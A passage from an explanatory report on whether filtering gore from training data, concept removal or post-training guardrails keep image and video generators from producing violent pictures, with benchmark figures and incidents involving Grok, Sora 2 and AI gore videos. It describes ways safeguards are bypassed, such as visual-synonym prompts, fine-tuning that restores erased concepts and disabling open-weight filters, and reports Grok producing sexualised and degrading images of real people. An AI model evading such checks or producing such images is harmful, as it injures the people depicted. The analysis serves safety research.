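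Cretu and colleagues warn that their stand-in, a child wearing glasses, is simpler than the material they care about. The study covers only pictures with faces. Many show no body, and any bodies are clothed, so the study provides little evidence about unusual poses, which also matter in pictures of torture. It also doesn't cover humiliation, which depends on how people treat each other.

### Content never learned and content suppressed

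To simulate a perfect filter, Cretu and colleagues used a cat-like Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been trained. The model could not generate the character from its name or from any of 20 descriptions, each tried five times. This supports the idea that a model can't generate a specific appearance from words alone, even when it has been trained on cats and cartoons.

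The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character, and 87 of 100 new pictures showed it wearing glasses. The model learned the character from the fine-tuning pictures and combined it with glasses, which it could already draw. When the researchers used a scrambled name for the character, the model learned to draw it but could not reliably add glasses. After they fine-tuned the text encoder too, 85 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses.

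A perfect filter therefore doesn't prevent relearning. But a model would probably need more than 200 examples to learn gore in general, because injuries vary with the cause, the part of the body and the angle, while a cartoon character looks much the same in every picture. It might need far fewer to learn one kind of wound.

Many other fine-tuning experiments start from models that learned something and then had it suppressed. One way to suppress it is concept removal, which edits a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested two concept-removal methods on ordinary objects and found that light fine-tuning brought the objects back in convincing detail. The editing apparently made the objects hard to request but left the models able to draw them.

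*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares six methods that had removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers fine-tuned each model for 100 steps, using one picture per step. With four of the methods, a detector then found the style in 81.5% to 98.5% of the pictures the models generated. With a fifth, CeFlune, this share rose from 1% to 100%. The sixth, AdvUnlearn, held up much better, with a rise from 8% to 27.5%. The fine-tuning pictures came from the original model, so anyone who still had that model could easily recover the style this way.

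Suppressed content can also return when nobody is trying to restore it. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on harmless Pokémon pictures after concept removal. In the worst case they reported for one removal method, the share of unsafe pictures rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. With a different combination of training methods, it barely changed, from 9.2% to 8.9%. The unsafe content came back before the models had learned the cartoon style, which suggests that fine-tuning first undid the suppression.

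A model that never learned a subject has no such knowledge to recover, so someone has to supply examples to teach it, as Cretu and colleagues did with the Pokémon character. This is an advantage of filtering, particularly for people who fine-tune a model on family photographs and don't want it to start producing gore.

Filtering's advantage has limits in image generators. Friedrich and colleagues' filtered model also became less safe after fine-tuning on safe pictures, possibly because it got better at drawing everything. Filtering made dangerous knowledge hard to restore in language models, but the image experiments show no comparable resistance. Nobody in these studies filtered a subject out of one generator's training data, suppressed it in an otherwise identical generator, and counted how many examples each needed to relearn it. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much better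 filtering works than concept removal against someone who has pictures of the subject to train on.

### Filtering as an added cost

Cretu told Koltermann that filtering makes pictures of children harder to generate, "but not hard enough to stop a determined user". One reply is that most people who misuse a generator are not very determined, so a filter that stops them is worth having even if others can get around it.

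Cretu and colleagues set a deliberately demanding standard. They calculate the total time for misuse as t₁ + t₂·Q, where t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ the time to make and check one picture, and Q the number of pictures needed. They suggest that a developer might want this total to exceed, for example, 20 years, and that adapting an open-weight model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch. No filter they tested comes close to meeting this standard. A much smaller obstacle could still prevent some harm, because a teenager who wants a gory picture of a classmate may give up after a few bad results, whereas people looking for child abuse images already risk prison and may work together to overcome obstacles.

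If filtering forces users to make more attempts, that is most useful when a company hosts the model. Suppose a monitoring system has an independent 20% chance of noticing each attempt. The chance of noticing a user at least once is 36% after two attempts and 93% after 12. A filter that achieves little by itself could therefore make other safeguards more effective. However, Cretu and colleagues did not test filtering together with other defences, and they point out that users can spread their attempts over several accounts.

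The case is weaker for open-weight models. One skilled person can restore the missing content and share the result, and then others need no skill to use it. Cretu and colleagues also describe tutorials that require little technical knowledge and web services that adapt a model to a particular person in one click. So the effort that matters is often that of the first person who succeeds, divided among everyone who uses the result.

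Filtering one model also can't create more work for a user than switching to a rival model that draws gore without fine-tuning, so filtering would do more good if the developers of similar open-weight models all did it.

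## Guardrails added after training, and what deployed generators have produced

In the experiments so far, generators trained on filtered data could still make many of the pictures their developers wanted to prevent, so developers need guardrails after training whether or not they filter. People who want alignment to be the main guardrail also think these later measures work well enough that developers can leave graphic violence in the training data.

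### Checks on the request

DALL·E 3, an older system from 2023, shows how a company can combine several guardrails. According to OpenAI, a user typed a request into ChatGPT, which could refuse it. A classifier checked the user's messages, and blocklists caught particular words. If the request passed, ChatGPT rewrote it as a more detailed prompt, leaving out the names of public figures, and sent it to the generator. Another classifier then examined the picture and could block it.

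A prompt classifier is fast and uses little compute, but it may miss what a conversation is about. A language model can take the whole conversation into account and might detect, for instance, that a request for a crime-scene photograph follows several messages about frightening a neighbour.

Checks on the prompt do not examine the generated image. OpenAI's testers got forbidden content out of early versions of DALL·E 3 by using what the company calls visual synonyms, which are harmless words for things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI took this as evidence that prompt checks are not enough. The problem is probably worse for gore than for pictures of a particular politician, because a user can ask for gore without mentioning any one name.

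Rewriting prompts can change what the user meant. Early versions of ChatGPT's rewriting sometimes added people to a scene that had none. If a system softened violent requests in this way, a painter who asked for a battle might get a peaceful scene, with no refusal to object to.

The evaluations OpenAI listed for DALL·E 3 covered sexually suggestive pictures, public figures and demographic bias, but not violence. The company has since tested violence separately, for Sora 2 and for ChatGPT Images 2.5, where few violent pictures got past the monitor. OpenAI used its own prompts and judged the results by its own rules, but these tests are still the best evidence that a hosted system can block most violent pictures, whatever its generator has learned.

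Adding more checks reduces failures but increases wrongful refusals. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of violent requests and wrongly stop 3% of harmless ones. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.2³ = 0.8% of violent requests would get through, but the checks would stop 1 − 0.97³ = 8.7% of harmless ones. Real mistakes overlap, because a violent request disguised well enough to pass one check may pass the others too. The checks therefore let through more violent requests than this calculation suggests, but stop fewer harmless ones.

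### Steering away from violence during generation

A developer can also intervene while the picture is forming. Many generators already exaggerate the influence of the prompt, a technique called guidance. At each step, the model estimates the direction from noise to image twice, once with the prompt (v_p) and once without it (v₀), and then follows

v₀ + s·(v_p − v₀), with s greater than 1.

Safe Latent Diffusion, a method from 2023, adds a third estimate, v_u, for a description of unwanted content such as violence, and pushes the picture the other way. In simplified form, the model follows

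v₀ + s·(v_p − v₀) − g·(v_u − v₀).

With g at zero, nothing changes. A larger g suppresses more of the unwanted content, but also more of whatever resembles it, so pushing a picture away from blood may also alter a red dress or an operating theatre. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes methods of this type as more flexible than filtering finished pictures, but notes that they must balance safety against picture quality and faithfulness to the prompt.

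This kind of guidance depends on what the generator has learned. If a model was trained without images of wounds, its estimate v_u for "wounds" may point towards red paint or frightened faces, and steering away from those would do little good. The idea that a model must learn from gore to avoid it, which Li and colleagues developed for toxic text, is therefore most plausible here. However, a model trained without gore also generates less of it, so there is less to steer away from.

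A separate classifier can also supply the knowledge of what to avoid. When DALL·E 3's output classifier detected a sexually suggestive picture, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to steer the generator away from such images. OpenAI reported that the released version then produced unintended or borderline suggestive pictures for 0.7% of prompts designed to cause them. OpenAI described this method only for sexual content, but in principle a classifier trained on gore could steer a generator that had seen none. The need for guidance therefore does not settle whether the generator should train on gore.

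### Checks on the finished picture

An output classifier checks the generated picture, so rewording the prompt does not directly evade it. But it can catch only what its developer built it to recognise. The safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion compares each picture with 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "porn". In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) scored it only on sexual images because they judged that it could not identify violent ones. A gory picture of clothed people could therefore pass. Friedrich and colleagues used the same filter as one of their four judges, so their results on violence rest on at most three.

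Qu and colleagues compared eight classifiers on about 10,000 images. They collected the images by searching for unsafe subjects in LAION-5B, a dataset of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, then labelled them by hand. The table gives each classifier's F1 score for violent images. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so a classifier scores well only if both are high.

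| Classifier | Web images | AI-generated images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.774 | 0.712 | 0.738 |
| Q16 | 0.693 | 0.612 | 0.648 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.606 | 0.629 | 0.615 |
| LLaVA | 0.413 | 0.632 | 0.550 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.247 | 0.533 | 0.426 |
| Stable Diffusion filter, NSFW_Detector, NudeNet | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model, did best, with a score of 0.738. If its precision and recall were equal, it missed about a quarter of the violent images, and about a quarter of the images it flagged were harmless. No classifier could have scored perfectly on this test, because the people who labelled the images agreed with one another only moderately.

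These results are from 2024, and all the classifiers in the table are old, but ShieldGemma 2's results in *Going PLACES* show that the problem persists. Cost and time may have become less of an obstacle. Qu and colleagues found GPT-4V impractical for large collections, at about $20 and 50 minutes per 1,000 images, but OpenAI now uses a reasoning model to check the images ChatGPT makes.

Style was one reason for the mistakes. Qu and colleagues found many fight scenes in an artistic style among the AI-generated violent images that the two best classifiers got wrong. To test the effect of style, they used Stable Diffusion to turn realistic violent and sexual images that the classifiers had recognised into oil paintings, varying the strength of the style. In general, the stronger the style, the fewer images the classifiers still recognised. The test used only 17 original images, but its result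 fits the cartoon gore cases described below.

These may not all have been mistakes. Qu and colleagues judged a picture by its content and apparent intention, regardless of style. A classifier that allows a painting of a martyrdom might fail by that standard but still do what most museum visitors would want.

Classifiers can also miss gore that fills only a small part of a picture, such as one mutilated body in the corner of a crowd scene. The first version of OpenAI's classifier for sexually suggestive pictures caught one of 64 test pictures, many of which had only a small offensive area. The company cleaned its training labels, pasted offensive patches into harmless pictures to make new training examples, and had the classifier examine three overlapping parts of each picture. The final version caught 50 of the 64. Similar methods would probably help with small areas of gore.

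### Removing violence from a trained model

Concept removal changes the generator's own parameters. In one common approach, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model so that it treats the unwanted concept as if it were a harmless substitute. Pham and colleagues write the aim as a sum of two squared errors. With the directions used above in place of their noise estimates, it is

‖v_new(u) − v_old(a)‖² + ‖v_new(k) − v_old(k)‖²,

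where u is the unwanted concept, a is the substitute and k is something the developer wants to keep. The first term might teach the model to draw a healthy arm when a prompt asks for a wounded one, and the second is there to stop it from forgetting how to draw a bandage. Another approach edits only the parameters that link words to parts of the picture. This is much faster but sometimes less stable.

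Developers often specify the concept to remove with a single keyword. Pham and colleagues argue that users can then ask for the same thing in other words, and that the model may lose related concepts as well. Removing "man", for example, also damages "woman", because the two share faces and bodies. Violence looks particularly hard to specify this way, because "blood" overlaps with surgery and nosebleeds, and "violence" covers scenes that have little in common. It is hard to think of any suitable keyword for degradation imagery.

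Their remedy is to fine-tune on the unwanted concept in many different contexts. For celebrities, this improved one measure of removal by roughly 50%, and the removed concepts were harder to recover. The tests covered celebrities, objects, copyrighted characters, nudity and artistic styles, but not violence. Suppressed content can also return after fine-tuning, so the prospect of removing gore later is not yet a good reason to include it in training.

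### Wrongful refusals

A company could stop every violent picture by refusing every request, so a failure rate means little without the rate of wrongful refusals. *UnsafeBench* shows this trade-off for hateful images. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the non-hateful ones, while GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. The non-hateful images also came from searches for hateful subjects, so they were harder to classify than what most users ask for, though they may be fairly similar to what historians of persecution ask for.

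Better training data can reduce both a classifier's misses and its false alarms. As OpenAI improved its classifier for DALL·E 3, the share of suggestive pictures it caught in data from early users rose from 73.5% to 93.9%. On a separate test, its false alarm rate fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

Even the improved rate could cause many wrongful refusals, for the same reason that a strict training-data filter removes mostly harmless images. If 1% of generated pictures were suggestive, the classifier would block about 11 harmless pictures for each suggestive one. The true ratio was probably much lower, because companies tend to test classifiers on difficult pictures.

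These figures concern sexual and hateful images. A similar test for gore would need requests from surgeons, war reporters, history teachers and horror directors, and a policy on which of those requests the system should accept. OpenAI counted nudity in a medical context among the violations it found in early versions of DALL·E 3. If a company treated injuries the same way, it would refuse many pictures for first-aid manuals, and those refusals would be correct under its own rules.

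Policies differ a good deal. LlavaGuard's rules make exceptions for education and history. Pugnana (2026) notes in *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* that TikTok prohibits extremely violent material. At the permissive end, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, mainly bans using its system for "causing harm or engaging in abusive activity", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. A rule about harm leaves room for fiction and news, but someone has to decide in each case whether a picture will cause harm.

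User complaints are a poor measure of wrongful refusals. When xAI tightened its moderation in 2026, some complaints came from forums for AI deepfakes (realistic fake pictures of real people), and the refusals those users objected to may well have been correct.

### Who can switch the guardrails off

A company that hosts its generator can keep these guardrails in place. It can also replace a weak classifier within days or close the account of someone who keeps asking for forbidden pictures.

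An open-weight model comes without such protection, because most guardrails are separate programs or settings that a user can simply leave out.

| Guardrail | Where it sits | Can someone who runs an open-weight model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by a language model | Between the user and the generator | Yes, if the language model is separate |
| Prompt classifier | Between the user and the generator | Yes |
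| Guidance | In the software that runs the generator | Yes |
| Output classifier | Between the generator and the user | Yes |
| Concept removal | In the generator's parameters | Not directly, but fine-tuning may reverse it |

Pham and colleagues note that users of open-source generators can easily disable output filters. People who use an open-weight model through someone else's website are still subject to that site's checks, but they can get forbidden images by switching to another site or downloading the model. Relying mainly on guardrails added after training is therefore reasonable for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it is a poor strategy for a developer that publishes the weights.

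### A survey of 17 open-weight models

Friedrich and colleagues found that newer open-weight generators produced unsafe pictures more often than older ones, which suggests that developers have not become better at making them safe. They ran their test prompts, nine in ten of them adversarial, on 17 models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and used LlavaGuard to classify the results. The unsafe-output rate rose by about 6 percentage points a year, or about 20 points over the period. Hate and self-harm content increased most steeply, while nudity stayed flat.

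Newer models tended to be less safe, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.58 (1 would mean that every model was less safe than all earlier ones). Release date accounts for about a third of the variation in the models' safety ranks. If there were no real trend, a correlation this strong would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. But that calculation treats the models as independent, and models from the same developer often share data and methods.

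Newer models follow prompts more closely and draw more realistically, so they may be better at producing what an adversarial prompt describes. The increase that Friedrich and colleagues measured in their own generators after fine-tuning on safe pictures supports this explanation, and they do not conclude that developers have become careless. Developers also have different aims, and one that tries to prevent only illegal images could succeed completely and still do badly on LlavaGuard's broader categories.

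Growing ability cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that gets better at drawing everything should also get better at drawing nudity. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that developers held nudity back by filtering sexual content while leaving other categories largely alone. That would encourage people who want to filter out gore, since it implies that an effort aimed at one category can offset years of technical progress. But the survey doesn't show what any of the developers did, and they may have suppressed nudity after training instead.

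Errors by the judge, LlavaGuard, may also have affected the trend. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their own models, LlavaGuard apparently misclassified badly drawn bodies from early in training as injured or naked. If it did the same with the oldest models in the survey, it overstated their unsafe-output rates, and the real increase was larger than 6 points a year.

### Grok before and after new safeguards

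Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it posted the results in public. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts over a few days, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate that 65% of Grok's images, or just over three million, were sexualised images of men, women or children.

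Those estimates cover sexualised images. There is no comparable count of violent ones, though Grok did produce some. Fugardi reported for the Southern Poverty Law Center, in *How Grok’s Deepfake Technology Is Being Weaponized Against Women Online*, that Grok made sexualised pictures of a woman's bloodied body on the day a US immigration agent killed her in Minneapolis. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes the same case, a photograph of a Holocaust survivor to which Grok had added a Nazi symbol, and requests for scenes that evoked physical assault.

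These are clear examples of degradation imagery, but filtering gore out of Grok's training data probably would not have prevented them. A user's photograph already shows the person and may already show the blood. The generator adds only clothing or a symbol, which it could have learned from harmless pictures. A guardrail that compared the request with the photograph would have had a better chance of stopping this, because the cruelty lies in combining them.

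The change in Grok's output in January is some of the best evidence that guardrails matter. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, analysed 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the figure had fallen below 10% by 13 or 14 January, which suggested that xAI had added some safeguards on X. Two weeks is too short a time to train a new generator on filtered data, so the fall must have come mostly from guardrails or from users asking for different things.

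Grok's website and app kept producing much more explicit pictures than Grok did on X. Different guardrails probably explain much of the gap, though the website and app may also attract users who ask for more explicit pictures. The case supports both sides to some extent. Guardrails can apparently reduce one kind of output quickly without retraining, but they protect people only where the company chooses to apply them. xAI applied them after the pictures had spread.

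IBTimes UK reported that researchers who spoke to WIRED thought xAI's new filters had reduced the number of generated pictures of real people undressed. But WIRED still found fully explicit videos of people who appeared to be synthetic. Users were getting past the filters by avoiding explicit terms, much as OpenAI's testers had done with DALL·E 3 in 2023.

### Violent videos from hosted generators

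Several cases since 2025 involve video. One YouTube channel showed only AI-generated shootings of women. Landymore's *YouTube Removes Disturbing AI Slop YouTube Channel* reports that it published 27 videos and drew more than 175,000 views from June 2025 until the news site 404 Media asked YouTube about it. A few months later, 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* described accounts on X and TikTok that specialised in videos of this kind, many of them showing teenage girls. The videos broke OpenAI's own rules, so its guardrails had failed to enforce them.

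Strangulation need not involve blood or an open wound. A model that has learned to draw hands, necks and frightened faces from ordinary videos may be able to combine them into such a scene, so even removing all gore from the training data might not have prevented these videos. It is harder to judge whether this would have prevented videos of shootings, because a realistic shooting may require the model to draw an injury.

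Testers have also deliberately produced violent videos with hosted generators. *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content*, by the campaign group Ekō, found that even basic prompts could produce them. Ekō's researchers opened four accounts registered to 13- and 14-year-olds and made 22 harmful videos of various kinds, Futurism reported. The app also recommended violent clips to accounts that had not made any, a product failure that has little to do with how the generator was trained.

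The Anti-Defamation League's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* describes a test of four video tools, all of which made clips related to violence. In one example, a cartoon child invites viewers to watch people die. The clip alludes to a gore website, and a moderator might well want to remove it. But the description mentions no injury, so counting such clips as violent output does not measure gore.

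Extremists often use these tools in a similar way. Graphika's *Close to the Edge* reports that online communities which glorify violence relied heavily on Sora to make lifelike videos of mass shooters, until OpenAI announced it would shut Sora down. In February 2026, GNET described people in three extremist communities using Viggle, an AI video tool, to show famous attackers dancing beside the number of people they had killed. These videos do harm by celebrating the killers, and a generator can make them without being able to depict wounds.

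These cases show that guardrails on hosted systems fail, but not how often. Reporters and campaigners look for failures and publish the ones they find, while refused requests leave no public record. Dozens of strangulation videos could come from a system that blocks almost every such request or from one that blocks hardly any.

These videos show even less about the effect of training data. OpenAI has not said how much violence it filtered out of Sora 2's training data, and nobody outside the company can try the same prompts on a version trained with a stricter filter. Such a version might have made the same videos, less convincing ones, or none.

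### Cartoon gore and real footage

In August 2026, Pugnana and two colleagues described a genre of TikTok video in which AI-generated fruit and vegetables with faces torture and mutilate one another. The bright, friendly style of an animated family film makes the videos look harmless, which may be how they get past TikTok's moderation. Some imitate killings by drug cartels, and others copy the opening of Islamic State propaganda films or use neo-Nazi symbols.

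Pugnana and colleagues worry that such videos make cruelty seem normal or funny to young viewers and draw some of them towards extremist groups. They may be right, but their evidence is the videos and the comments beneath them. They did not track any viewers, and they give no figures for how many such videos exist.

One commenter claimed that "AI learnt from the cartel" to make a video. The generator may have trained on real cartel footage, or its user may have watched such footage and described it in a prompt. The video would look much the same either way, and the researchers do not identify the generators, so their training data cannot be checked. A model can also assemble a new combination, such as a carrot with a saw, from harmless parts.

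404 Media's *‘Minion Gore’ Videos Use AI to Post Murder to Instagram* describes how other people used Runway, an AI video generator, to make footage of real murders look like the animated *Minions* films. The videos gained thousands of views before the platforms removed them. As with the altered photographs on X, the generator only restyles violence that the user supplies, so a naive model might do the job just as well. A check on the uploaded video could catch the original footage, but a check on the result has to recognise a murder in a cartoon, and the classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested were weak on artistic styles.

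The people in that footage suffer the wrong described in the consent argument, even if no developer ever trained a model on their deaths. Keeping their images out of a training set does not stop anyone from uploading them to a finished product.

Someone who wanted such footage to restyle, or to teach an open-weight model what its developer had left out, could find it easily. Fisher and Bradley (2025), in *Gore and Violent Extremism*, searched 24 gore websites and found more than 12,000 examples of terrorist material, the largest share of it produced by Islamic State. Most of the sites let visitors download videos or share them on social media. The same 24 sites drew an average of over 24 million visits a month in 2026, according to *Online harms affect youth* (2026), a publication of the United Nations' crime and justice research institute (UNICRI). Thirteen of them had no barrier to entry,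 and two only asked visitors to confirm that they were over 18.
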